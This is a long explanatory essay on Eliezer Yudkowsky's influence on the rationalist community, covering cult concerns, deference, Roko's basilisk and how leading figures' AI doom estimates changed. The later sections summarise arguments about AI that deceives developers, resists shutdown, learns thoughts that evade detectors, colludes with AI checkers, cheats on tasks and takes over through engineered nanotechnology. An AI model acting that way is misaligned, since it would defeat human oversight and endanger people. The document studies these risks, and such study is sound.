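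When prominent computer scientists began to warn about extinction from AI, members who had read Yudkowsky for years could reasonably feel vindicated. He had been right that the subject mattered, but that doesn't show that his probabilities are accurate, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disputes the quality of his wider record.

### His warnings about cults

Yudkowsky was worrying about followers before LessWrong existed. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007), he argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep working against it, just as a house stays cool only while the air conditioning is running. He attributed the drift to ordinary habits, such as favouring insiders over outsiders or assuming that a person who is right about one thing is right about everything, so neither a noble cause nor calling it "rationality"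 protects a group. His example was the novelist Ayn Rand's circle, which praised reason and objective reality but, he thought, still became half a cult.

One reader replied that a group devoted to rationality ought to do better than others, because it has publicly accepted a standard that critics can hold it to. Another answered that such a group could redefine rationality to exclude the critic's methods. The first reader has a point. Rationalists do accuse one another of bias in terms they learned from the Sequences, and they can't easily dismiss the accusation, but this helps only if someone makes it.

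Later that month, in *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky explained why the question "This isn't a cult, is it?" annoyed him. Lists of cult characteristics, he said, include traits that political parties and companies also have, such as a hierarchy or a tendency to assume that outside critics have hidden motives. Groups have these traits to different degrees, so he thought it more useful to ask about each trait than to ask whether a group is a cult. A cultish group may also be right about its central idea, so people have to judge the idea separately. He suspected that most people who ask the question are afraid of looking strange to their friends. Real cults exploit the same fear, because a recruit whose new friends all agree will be just as afraid of looking strange to them.

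Yudkowsky admitted that both of his causes, AI and rationality, were at risk of becoming cultish, and that advising people how to think is inherently dangerous. But he refused to reassure anyone because, he said, a real guru would have an elaborate argument ready for why his group was not a cult. He told readers to look at how a group reasons and decide for themselves whether they wanted to join.

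This is reasonable advice, but the people who need it most will find it hardest to follow. Someone who learned what good reasoning looks like from the Sequences will probably conclude that LessWrong meets that standard. They would learn more by asking someone with a different education.

He returned to the subject in March 2009, a few weeks after LessWrong opened, with *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*. He wrote that the accusation used to frighten him because he could not check whether his readers agreed with him for good reasons. Then he found users of the technology forum Hacker News making the same accusation against its owner, the essayist and startup investor Paul Graham. One had compared startup founders' long hours to the sleep deprivation that cults impose. Yudkowsky thought this absurd and concluded that people who pride themselves on nonconformity are uneasy about admiring anyone.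 He felt no such unease himself and called Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the most awesome book he had ever read.

Yudkowsky's comparison with Graham is less reassuring than he intended. To show that the charge against Graham was absurd, he pointed out that Graham was independently wealthy, did not ask readers for donations, was not working on dangerous AI and was not trying to save the world. Yudkowsky did ask for donations and was trying to save the world from AI, and a critic who thought the charge fair in his case would point to these differences.

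Some of his readers were uneasy too. One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything and would praise him without limit, but knew that people who agree with a charismatic leader about everything have usually stopped thinking, and that they too believe they reached their opinions by logic. The commenter knew of no way except "the hard way" to tell whether their own agreement was different. Another reader was trying to read every book Yudkowsky had read in the hope of becoming as clever as he was, but felt bad about it because Yudkowsky had warned against copying what experts do without understanding why they do it.

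### When to trust yourself over the experts

In 2017 Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book that defends people who sometimes trust their own judgment over experts'. It argues against epistemic modesty, which *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, loosely describes as a reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person.

The first half of the book explains how an institution full of able people can keep making the same mistake because nobody who could correct it would gain by doing so. An outsider can then be right where the institution is wrong. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economists' blogs, he became confident that its policies were costing the country trillions of dollars. New leaders at the bank later changed course, and he took the growth that followed as confirmation.

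He had not worked this out alone, however. In the book's chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he says that people usually learn that a system is broken from economists who blog about it or from friends who have suffered under it. He gives American health care as an example. So the independence he recommends often means choosing which experts to believe. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky about AI over a more sceptical professor is doing much the same as he did when he trusted the bloggers over the bank.

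The second half attacks modesty as a general rule. The best argument for modesty starts from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two ideal reasoners who begin with the same prior probabilities must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Real people disagree all the time, so at least one side in each dispute must be making a mistake, and nobody has an obvious right to assume it is the other side. Defenders of modesty conclude that people should move towards one another. In the strongest version, your opinion should count for no more than that of any other equally competent person. If you would say 80% on your own and nine equally competent people would each say 10%, you should say 17%, the average of all ten.

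Yudkowsky objects that this kind of modesty throws away evidence. He thinks people who know Bayes' theorem and have practised avoiding common errors should consider that when estimating their own reliability, instead of assuming they are average. He also thinks nobody applies modesty consistently. When someone defended it to him, he asked why this person did not believe in God, as most people do. The answer was "No. Just no." Yudkowsky said that if this was allowed, he could also say "just no" to interpretations of quantum mechanics he rejected. He also imagined a real superintelligence that would have to conclude it was a psychiatric patient if it followed the modest rule, because everyone who had previously believed themselves far more intelligent than a human was mentally ill.

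These examples count most against a version of modesty that treats everyone as equally reliable. A more careful defender would defer only to people who know the subject at least as well, and so would not have to count everyone's opinion about God. But Yudkowsky is right that deciding who those people are takes judgment. His own argument also has a gap, because a person's reasons for thinking they reason well come from the same mind whose reliability is in question, and crackpots have such reasons too. Yudkowsky replies that no advice can prevent crackpots from misusing it, just as no programming language can prevent people from writing bad code. That is true, but it doesn't help an honest reader of the Sequences who wants to know whether they now reason better or only feel as if they do.

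Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (time or money already spent that can't be recovered). He wanted to write a careful script that any LessWrong meetup could use. She wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed when an experienced organiser tried it. Because he had heard her reasons and overruled them, he concluded that she was at least as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard him out, and he gives Bostrom similar credit. He points out that an outsider comparing their records at the time would have backed him.

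His position therefore allows deferring to people who have earned it, preferably by being right when you were confident they were wrong. One reader, commenting on *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, took the book's lesson to be that people should decide case by case when to trust experts, and that general rules about it do harm. The reader agreed but found this fairly obvious, and had never come across the extreme modesty that the book attacks.

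### Why some readers defer to a writer who told them not to

Some of Yudkowsky's readers nevertheless treated disagreement with him as arrogance. After the book came out, he complained about people who asked how anyone dared to think they were better than Eliezer Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. He wondered whether they were joking, since he had just written a small book, half of it against this way of thinking. He said the right response to someone who claimed to be better than him at something was to ask for evidence. He thought he had done at least a hundred times what anyone could expect of him to prevent such deference, and said of his readers that "they are not my puppets".

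A critic on LessWrong thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for how members saw him. Yudkowsky had warned against authority, but he had also played with the idea of himself as an incomprehensibly powerful mind, and the critic thought readers remembered this better than his warnings. Readers also simplified some of his other ideas. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer" he advised against using political examples to teach reasoning when other examples would do, but some members treated this as a rule against talking about politics at all.

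Another member replied that most people on LessWrong would call Yudkowsky overconfident or even arrogant. In this member's view, people gain little status there by repeating him and do better to develop their own version of rationalism, similar enough to the usual one for others to follow but different enough to be interesting. This fits the prominence of writers such as Alexander and Christiano, who made their names partly by disagreeing with him, but it applies less well to a newcomer with no reputation, who may have no developed view to offer.

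Trying to think independently can lead people to defer to someone else. Jessica Taylor, the AI researcher who told Brennan that rationalists outsource their thinking to unusual authorities, said they start from the belief that society behaves very badly in some ways, for instance by developing AI that can improve itself, and that ordinary trust in experts is unreliable. They conclude that they must work things out for themselves, but some can't do it well. Brennan adds that people who realise this may look for someone who seems more right than the experts. Yudkowsky is an obvious candidate, since his essays persuaded many rationalists to doubt the experts.

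The census provides an indirect check because it covers other subjects on which Yudkowsky has strong opinions. In the Sequences he argues that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, is plainly correct. In 2023, 428 people gave a probability for it, with a median of 50%. A quarter of them said 20% or less, and a quarter said 80% or more. The median was again 50% in 2024. These answers are far from agreement with him, and are about what one would expect from people who had heard a good argument on a subject they couldn't judge for themselves.

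The results on cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, are more mixed. Yudkowsky has signed up and urges others to do the same. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance that it would work at 10%. Only 4.6% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, though that is a far larger share than in the general public. Another 21.5% said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it, and 28.9% did not want to. Yudkowsky may have persuaded the people who are interested, or his writing may have attracted people who already liked the idea.

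In the 2024 survey, 36.3% of respondents felt very comfortable with their ability at "speaking truth against social pressure", 50.0% somewhat comfortable, and 13.7% not at all. The member who runs the survey did not believe these answers, because respondents claimed more confidence in this than in calibration, which they can practise at home. These answers measure how independent people feel, so a devoted follower could give the same answer as a real dissenter.

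### Roko's basilisk

Yudkowsky acted most clearly as a ruler in July 2010, when he still moderated LessWrong. A user named Roko Mijic posted a thought experiment about an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence. To make sure that people helped create it, the superintelligence might commit to punishing anyone who had known it could exist and had not worked to bring it about. The threat would apply only to people who had heard of the idea, so reading the post would put the reader in danger. This is why people later named the thought experiment after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

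Roko had based the argument on Yudkowsky's work. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every agent that reasons the same way, so two such agents can in principle cooperate without communicating. Roko suggested that a future AI might use the same kind of reasoning to blackmail people in the past. According to Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI.

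Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject. The ban lasted five years. He did not think the argument worked. He said that the AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, and that this kind of blackmail would require people to know far more about the future AI than they can. But Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want other readers to become obsessed with it. He also feared that someone might find a version that worked.

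Many members objected to one man suppressing an argument on a site devoted to open debate, especially because the ban stopped people from publicly explaining the argument's flaws. One user threatened to very slightly raise the risk of human extinction every time a moderator deleted a post. Other users had a low opinion of this protest, and in December 2010 the protester wrote a post about losing 100 karma in six hours.

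The ban also failed, because the mystery attracted attention. In 2014 *Slate* published an article calling the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and many outsiders came to believe that LessWrong's users lived in fear of it. Gwern, a well-known contributor, said that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously, and reports of widespread panic appear to have been exaggerated.

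The episode shows that Yudkowsky could control what members posted, a power he no longer has, and that he was willing to use it without persuading them first. It gave him little authority over their opinions, since many of them thought he had made a serious mistake and said so.

### Is the community a cult?

Members were applying cult checklists to themselves more than a decade ago. In one early LessWrong discussion, a user went through six warning signs that the sociologist Eileen Barker drew from her research on new religious movements. They include cutting members off from society, making important decisions for them, drawing sharp lines between insiders and outsiders, and having leaders who claim divine authority. The user thought that between two and four of the six applied to LessWrong, but that only a single-minded focus on a goal clearly did, and that sign would also apply to a good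 cancer charity. Another user, who had spent two weekends at the house where Yudkowsky's institute lodged visiting researchers, found a lot of disagreement there. People at the house were generally expected to have read most of the Sequences, which include Yudkowsky's essays on cults.

Other members were more uneasy. One compared Yudkowsky unfavourably with the physicist Richard Feynman, who was enormously influential in his field but didn't officiate at weddings, and thought that both Yudkowsky and the community wanted him to be a guru. Another said that calling him one of the world's foremost intellects was the kind of behaviour that gave LessWrong a bad name.

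The most detailed investigation is Brennan's, from August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to Black Lotus, Leverage Research, the Zizians and similar groups, as well as others who knew the community's early history. Brennan was close to some of the interviewees, which probably made them more candid than they would have been with an outside reporter, but may also have made Brennan gentler on the wider community. The article mentions perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have done no harm.

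Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan calls an alleged rapist. Its members used ideas from a role-playing game to free themselves from social convention, and because Dill supposedly understood the system best, he gained a lot of control over them. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and he picked apart outsiders' choices to reveal the hidden motive. One former member thought this teaching did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to learn to trust people again. When a follower complained about him, Dill would ask several others what they thought and send the one who took his side to talk to the complainer.

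Leverage had no single wrongdoer. According to Brennan's interviewees, a trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session, then lie awake with panic attacks from a session she had undergone herself. Staff lived, worked and dated within the organisation, which also provided meals and transport and handled their mail, so leaving meant losing nearly everything at once. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups, such as one developing a cryptocurrency, couldn't see what was going wrong in the others.

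Academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed and blamed the beliefs. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means following an argument to its conclusion and acting on it. This is dangerous when the argument is wrong. At Leverage, for example, people set a firm intention to tell the truth and then reported what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

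Fear of AI made the problem worse. Members who expected human extinction but lacked the skills to help prevent it attached themselves to any project that promised them a role. Some spent long hours trying to fix their own minds so that they could be useful. Many had no money, lacked a secure home or had poor mental health, which made it harder to refuse demands or leave. The high stakes also seemed to justify almost any sacrifice. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that caring for him was therefore a way to do good, however much it harmed them.

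Several interviewees said the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult. Brennan thinks the essays implicitly promise that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and make them part of a small elite shaping humanity's future. This promise attracts people who want an authority to perfect them and assign them a role. Yudkowsky's novel may encourage the same hope, since its hero stands more or less alone against an uncaring world.

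But Brennan does not find that Yudkowsky wants to be that authority. He keeps out of community building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages members from isolating themselves. He rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. None of the harmful groups in the article answered to him. Dill ran one of them, and at Leverage the trouble came from lower-ranking members.

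Yudkowsky's distance counts against the charge that he runs a cult, though it doesn't clear him of all responsibility. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky's essays raised expectations that no real community could meet, and he was not around when disappointed readers looked for someone else to meet them. This account is hard to weigh, since many people have read the Sequences and few joined a harmful group. Brennan also had no comparison with other groups, such as churches or startups. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting.

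The Zizians are poor evidence for a cult around Yudkowsky, because they regarded the community's leaders as enemies. They were a small group of vegan anarchists around a blogger known as Ziz, and some of them protested outside a CFAR retreat in California in 2019. Brennan attributes their violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it in earnest for years before anyone was hurt. They did take some ideas from the community. Ziz wrote that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world, a fear that resembles Roko's basilisk. Members might well ask why the community's ideas appealed to such people, but the Zizians were clearly not following Yudkowsky's instructions.

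Some critics object to the whole movement. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who has written a book about technology as a religion, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore common sense about present problems and focus on a fantastical future. This describes how some rationalists live, including the people in Brennan's article who saw no point in ordinary careers if humanity was about to die. But Epstein is assuming that the danger is fantastical, which is what rationalists and their critics disagree about. People who worried about nuclear war in the 1950s also gave up a lot for a disaster that had not happened.

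Criticism from people who know the community well is harder to dismiss. In 2021 Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, published a long account of her time there. She argued that some of what had hurt people at Leverage, such as secrecy and an overwhelming sense of what was at stake, was also present around MIRI and CFAR. Anna Salamon, who still runs CFAR, made a related point to the *New York Times* for its reporting on the Zizians. If AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, she said, "that's already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics." She was describing the pressure this belief puts on people, which can exist without a leader.

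Postrationalists, many of them former rationalists, make the milder complaint that the community was somewhat dogmatic and neglected parts of life that are hard to analyse, such as ritual, intuition and the body. Most of them left without much trouble and kept their friends, unlike most people who leave cults. Some had not really left, since 3.9% of respondents to the 2023 census called themselves postrationalists and another 12.4% "sorta" did.

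Brennan ends with advice for members, including that they should check an argument themselves, or talk to someone outside their circle of friends whom they didn't meet through the group, before accepting a claim because everyone around them seems to believe it. This was hard to do for most of LessWrong's history, because few people outside the community had studied the case for AI doom closely enough to be worth asking. It is easier now that many computer scientists independent of Yudkowsky have considered the question and reached different answers.

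## How have Yudkowsky's and other leading members' estimates of doom changed, and why?

Yudkowsky was at first optimistic about AI. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he expected it to end disease, poverty and death. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten it. He assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would know better than we do what is right and act on it, so nobody would need to give it good goals.

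Yudkowsky dropped this assumption in the early 2000s and described the change in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. He had come to think of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. A very intelligent mind could understand what humans value without caring about it. AI theorists call this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats a mind's abilities and goals as independent. If the thesis is true, the institute's original plan could have killed everyone. Yudkowsky therefore turned the institute towards making AI safe.

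Yudkowsky did not yet say that doom was nearly certain. He spent much of the next fifteen years on the theory of alignment, which made sense only if a small group had some chance of solving the problem. He rarely put a number on that chance, so we can't trace his P(doom) through those years. In a published discussion with other researchers in November 2021, someone asked how he would redirect the field if he were in charge. He answered that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2023, people were quoting his P(doom) as above 90%.

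### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Because it appeared on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure whether he meant it. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the post was serious. The jokes were the title and a closing answer in which he half pretends that the rest is a joke.

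*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply on the same site, summarises the post as three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; that people should still try to maximise the log odds of survival; and that they should do this by thinking of their work as helping humanity to die with dignity.

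The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base two, doubling the odds adds one unit to the log odds. Raising humanity's chance from 1% to 2% adds about one unit, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so when the chances are known, a higher chance of survival always scores above a lower one. On this scale, someone who starts near zero can see that a small gain is worth working for.

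Yudkowsky also wanted people to stop planning for an easier world than the one they live in. Someone who can't bear a 1% chance of survival may make one assumption that makes the problem easier, then another. If three such assumptions are independent and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1%, so a plan that needs all of them is almost certainly useless. He also warned readers against acting unethically out of desperation.

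Many of the objections were to the post's mood. *Don't die with dignity* calls the phrase demotivating and borrows an alternative from card players, who "play to their outs" by working out which cards could still let them win. The two attitudes are fairly close, although a player who counts on one particular card is making the kind of convenient assumption Yudkowsky warned about. Another reader replied with an obscenity and said they would fight harder for a future they wanted than for dignity.

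Others welcomed the post. One reader decided to work on alignment because of it. Another, who put the chance of success at about 30%, upvoted it because they thought people should state their beliefs openly. A third thought so highly of the reasoning at MIRI that they adopted its expectations. This was deference, since the post contained little of the argument for its pessimism. At least one reader had already seen a private draft that contained the arguments, presumably an early version of the list Yudkowsky published two months later.

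### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

*AGI Ruin* (June 2022), subtitled "A List of Lethalities", has 43 numbered points. Yudkowsky called it a poorly organised list of rants, but most of the points belong to a single argument. He takes for granted the orthogonality thesis and the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) covers those basics in a shorter, ten-point case, beginning with how powerful general intelligence is.

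Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thinks we won't get the century of trial and error needed to write that textbook.

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that AI will not stop at the human level. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He thinks an AI that surpassed us in general ability could easily become too powerful to stop. In his usual example, it emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins together. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines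 that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much.

Engineers therefore have to get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". They can experiment on weaker systems, but they get no second attempt with one that can kill everybody. He thinks most of the danger comes from this. People can solve very hard problems with unlimited attempts, and he expects they would solve alignment that way too.

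Yudkowsky argues that the leading developer can't escape the problem by stopping, because others will catch up. He reckoned that two years after one project became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. A weak AI might be safe, but it couldn't stop them, so he thinks the leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something that prevents anyone else from building a deadly one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power the task needs. An AI that powerful would have to be safe for some reason other than weakness.

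That leaves developers training an AI in conditions where mistakes are survivable and relying on it to behave well in conditions where they aren't. Yudkowsky expects this to fail, largely because of what happened in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for a long time what people wanted led them to do so. Then humans rapidly invented many technologies, including contraception, that let them get what they wanted without having children. Their intelligence still worked well enough in the new conditions to take them to the Moon, but the goal natural selection had "trained" them for did not carry over.

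He thinks the same will happen with AI because training corrects false beliefs, which lead to bad predictions, but not mistaken goals. An AI with the wrong goal may do everything right in training, so nothing pushes it towards the right one. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over into new situations better than its alignment will.

Developers might try to make an AI "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction, so that humans could switch it off if its goals turned out to be wrong. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off. MIRI tried and failed to define an agent that would let humans shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system on arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn the exception, but the exception will probably break when it meets very different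 problems. The alternative is an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and so needs no correction, but he thinks this is far too complicated to get right the first time.

Yudkowsky also thinks that inspecting AIs won't save us. Nobody can read an AI's plans from the enormous tables of numbers inside it. If developers build a detector for dangerous thoughts and train the AI until the detector finds none, they are partly training it to have thoughts the detector misses. Humans can't reliably check a plan made by something more intelligent than they are, and an AI checker might strike a deal with the AI it is checking. He adds that the field of AI safety is making no real progress on these problems and that nobody has a plan.

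Near-certainty is a reasonable conclusion if every part of this argument is right, but some parts are stronger than others. The claim that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone is hard to dispute. The argument from evolution rests on one case, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, though he replies that it is the only case we have of an optimising process producing general intelligence. One case is enough to show that a system's goals can differ from what it was trained for, but not how often they will, especially when the people training it know about the problem and are trying to prevent it.

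### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt "coup", and that governments might respond uselessly even if everyone agreed on the danger. He also agreed that people should maximise log odds rather than assume a convenient world. He gave no overall probability of doom, but three of his disagreements explain much of why his estimate is lower than Yudkowsky's.

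**Gradual or sudden progress.** Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in ability. Christiano expects AI systems to do AI research much as humans do and to improve at it gradually, without crossing a special threshold for self-improvement. He argues that weaker AIs will have either transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways" before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited to strike, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, and that training would weed out an AI that held back.

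Christiano expects gradual change, but he thinks AI will probably go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, and perhaps months. He has elsewhere called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* quoted him as putting the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30%.

Suppose doom is 90% likely if progress is sudden and 20% likely if it is gradual. Someone who gives a 90% chance of sudden progress has a P(doom) of 83% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%), while someone who gives a 30% chance has a P(doom) of 41%. Their estimates differ by 42 points even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

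Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that we must succeed on the first critical try, but accuses him of moving from this to the much stronger claim that we can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky had argued that many problems would not show up in weak systems, and that AIs might start deceiving their developers only at a late stage. Christiano replies that researchers can create and study deception in advance, and that if they solve it, they can then study the problems it would have hidden.

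He also prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy, because breeders choose the traits they want and can change course. He thinks that breeders selecting humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have succeeded across the range of behaviour we see today. He concedes that the result might still fail to hold at abilities far beyond ours.

This makes a technical failure less likely, but it does less to lower the total risk. Companies can make useful products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to act on the experiments' results. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder". Someone persuaded by him might move some of their P(doom) from scenarios where nobody could have known how to align AI to scenarios where people knew how and didn't bother.

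**AI help with alignment.** Christiano expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Such systems could suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose fixes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could check the results. Christiano answers that verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field.

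He has a good point about most engineering, where people can see whether a bridge stands or a program runs. It is less convincing for alignment, where a bad solution may look fine until the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano concedes that AI help doesn't eliminate the problem. How much AI help should lower P(doom) depends on whether it speeds up alignment work at least as much as the capabilities work that makes alignment urgent. If it speeds up only capabilities work, P(doom) should rise.

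Christiano also complains that Yudkowsky treats each hope as though its failure settled the matter. If survival requires overcoming five independent obstacles and we have an even chance with each, humanity survives about 3% of the time. If any one of five independent hopes would be enough, and each has only a 10% chance, humanity survives about 41% of the time. The real situation has features of both, and the hopes are probably not independent, since a sudden jump in AI ability could ruin all five. But the comparison shows why even a long list of good objections to particular proposals need not make doom nearly certain.

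Christiano's broadest criticism is that Yudkowsky's confidence goes well beyond his arguments. He thinks society has put so little effort into alignment that we mostly don't know how hard it is, and he doesn't regard MIRI's failure to define corrigibility as much evidence that nobody can. He invited Yudkowsky to make predictions that would show whose intuitions were better. If we don't know how hard alignment is, that is a reason to avoid estimates of doom near 1% as well as those near 99%.

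Christiano warned that he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so readers who found them convincing may have done so partly because they trusted him. After his post appeared, one researcher commented that they had privately written their own list of objections when *AGI Ruin* came out, and that it overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private, and whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. If some were, LessWrong was less united behind Yudkowsky in early June 2022 than it looked.

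### The spread in March 2023

In March 2023, Scott Alexander collected several people's estimates of the chance of doom. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was at 2%, and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, at 3%. Christiano was at 10 to 20%, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, at 35%. Alexander put Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, at 50% on a related question, and Yudkowsky above 90%. Alexander's own estimate was about 33%, though he said he went back and forth on it more than he could justify.

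The list shows that well-known people in and around the community disagreed enormously when Yudkowsky was its most famous voice. Alexander pointed out that it leaves out some pessimists. He had trouble thinking of others who were famous and had publicly given a number, and he warned that readers might wrongly conclude that nobody else was above 50%.

The list also mixes different questions. In August 2022, Karnofsky was writing about what would happen if someone developed transformative AI very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Christiano's more detailed estimates, published a month after the list, could have put him in several places on it.

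### Whose estimates have changed?

Few leading figures have given two dated estimates of the same thing. The table includes some well-known pairs of estimates that measure different things, because readers could easily mistake them for changes of mind.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | about 5% (2021) | above 10% (2022) | Yes, catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
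| Dan Hendrycks | about 20% (2021) | above 80% (2023) | Apparently |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% (2024) | 70–80% (2025) | Roughly |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% (2023) | 20% (2026) | Roughly, AI killing humanity |
| Will MacAskill | 3% (2023) | 1–10% (2025) | Unclear |
| Paul Christiano | about 10% (2019) | 22% or 46% (2023) | No |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% (2023) | 5–50% (2026) | No |

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, at least doubled his estimate in about a year, but it remained far below Yudkowsky's. He later wrote that the danger had long felt abstract, even while he worked on it, and that newer AI systems had made it feel real. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate more than anyone else in the table, though he is better described as an AI safety researcher than as a member of the rationalist community.

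Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, was already very pessimistic in 2024, when he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The difference between 70% and "70 to 80%" is too small to suggest that his view has changed much.

Christiano's figures rose sharply, but he also changed what they measured. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he estimated how much AI risk reduced the expected value of the future, so a 20% chance of losing half that value counted the same as a 10% chance of losing all of it. He used the figure to decide whether the work was worth doing. If a good research effort could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and one extra person could contribute a thousandth of that improvement, they would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, which he thought "a good deal". He added that his figure would be above 10% if AI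 came soon, so shorter timelines would have raised his estimate even under the original definition.

Aaronson said his range of 5 to 50% depends on the definition of doom. The range includes every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. MacAskill's later range includes his earlier figure, so it doesn't indicate a change in either direction.

### Why Alexander is at 20%

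Alexander explained his reasons in unusual detail in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). His 20% is the chance that the first AIs to cross a "point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. After that point, as he defines it, humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to kill them. The definition sets no date, so shorter timelines affect the figure mainly by leaving researchers less time.

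Alexander would put the chance of doom at 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. His estimate falls to 20% partly because they are doing more than that, but mainly because he expects AI to help. The least intelligent AI that could solve alignment might be no better than a top human researcher, he argues, since a company could run millions of copies to do what would amount to centuries of work. If that AI arrives before any AI that could take over, it may solve the problem for us. Christiano made a similar argument in 2022.

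Alexander is also encouraged that current language models seem surprisingly friendly and don't appear to plot. Early writers on AI risk worried that nobody could teach a machine the full complexity of human values, but language models seem to have learned a lot about them already. Developers can use that knowledge by having one AI judge another's answers during training. In experiments on "emergent misalignment", training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. Alexander finds some hope in this, since it suggests that training an AI to be good in some ways may make it good more generally.

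None of this proves that a model has the goals its makers intended. *AGI Ruin* also predicts good behaviour from weak systems, including some that would later turn on us, so friendly chatbots are weaker evidence than they seem. They are still some evidence. If misaligned AIs would behave well at this stage 80% of the time, and aligned ones almost always would, then seeing good behaviour should make us slightly more hopeful. However, Alexander notes that many current AIs cheat on their tasks, which suggests that trouble will start early.

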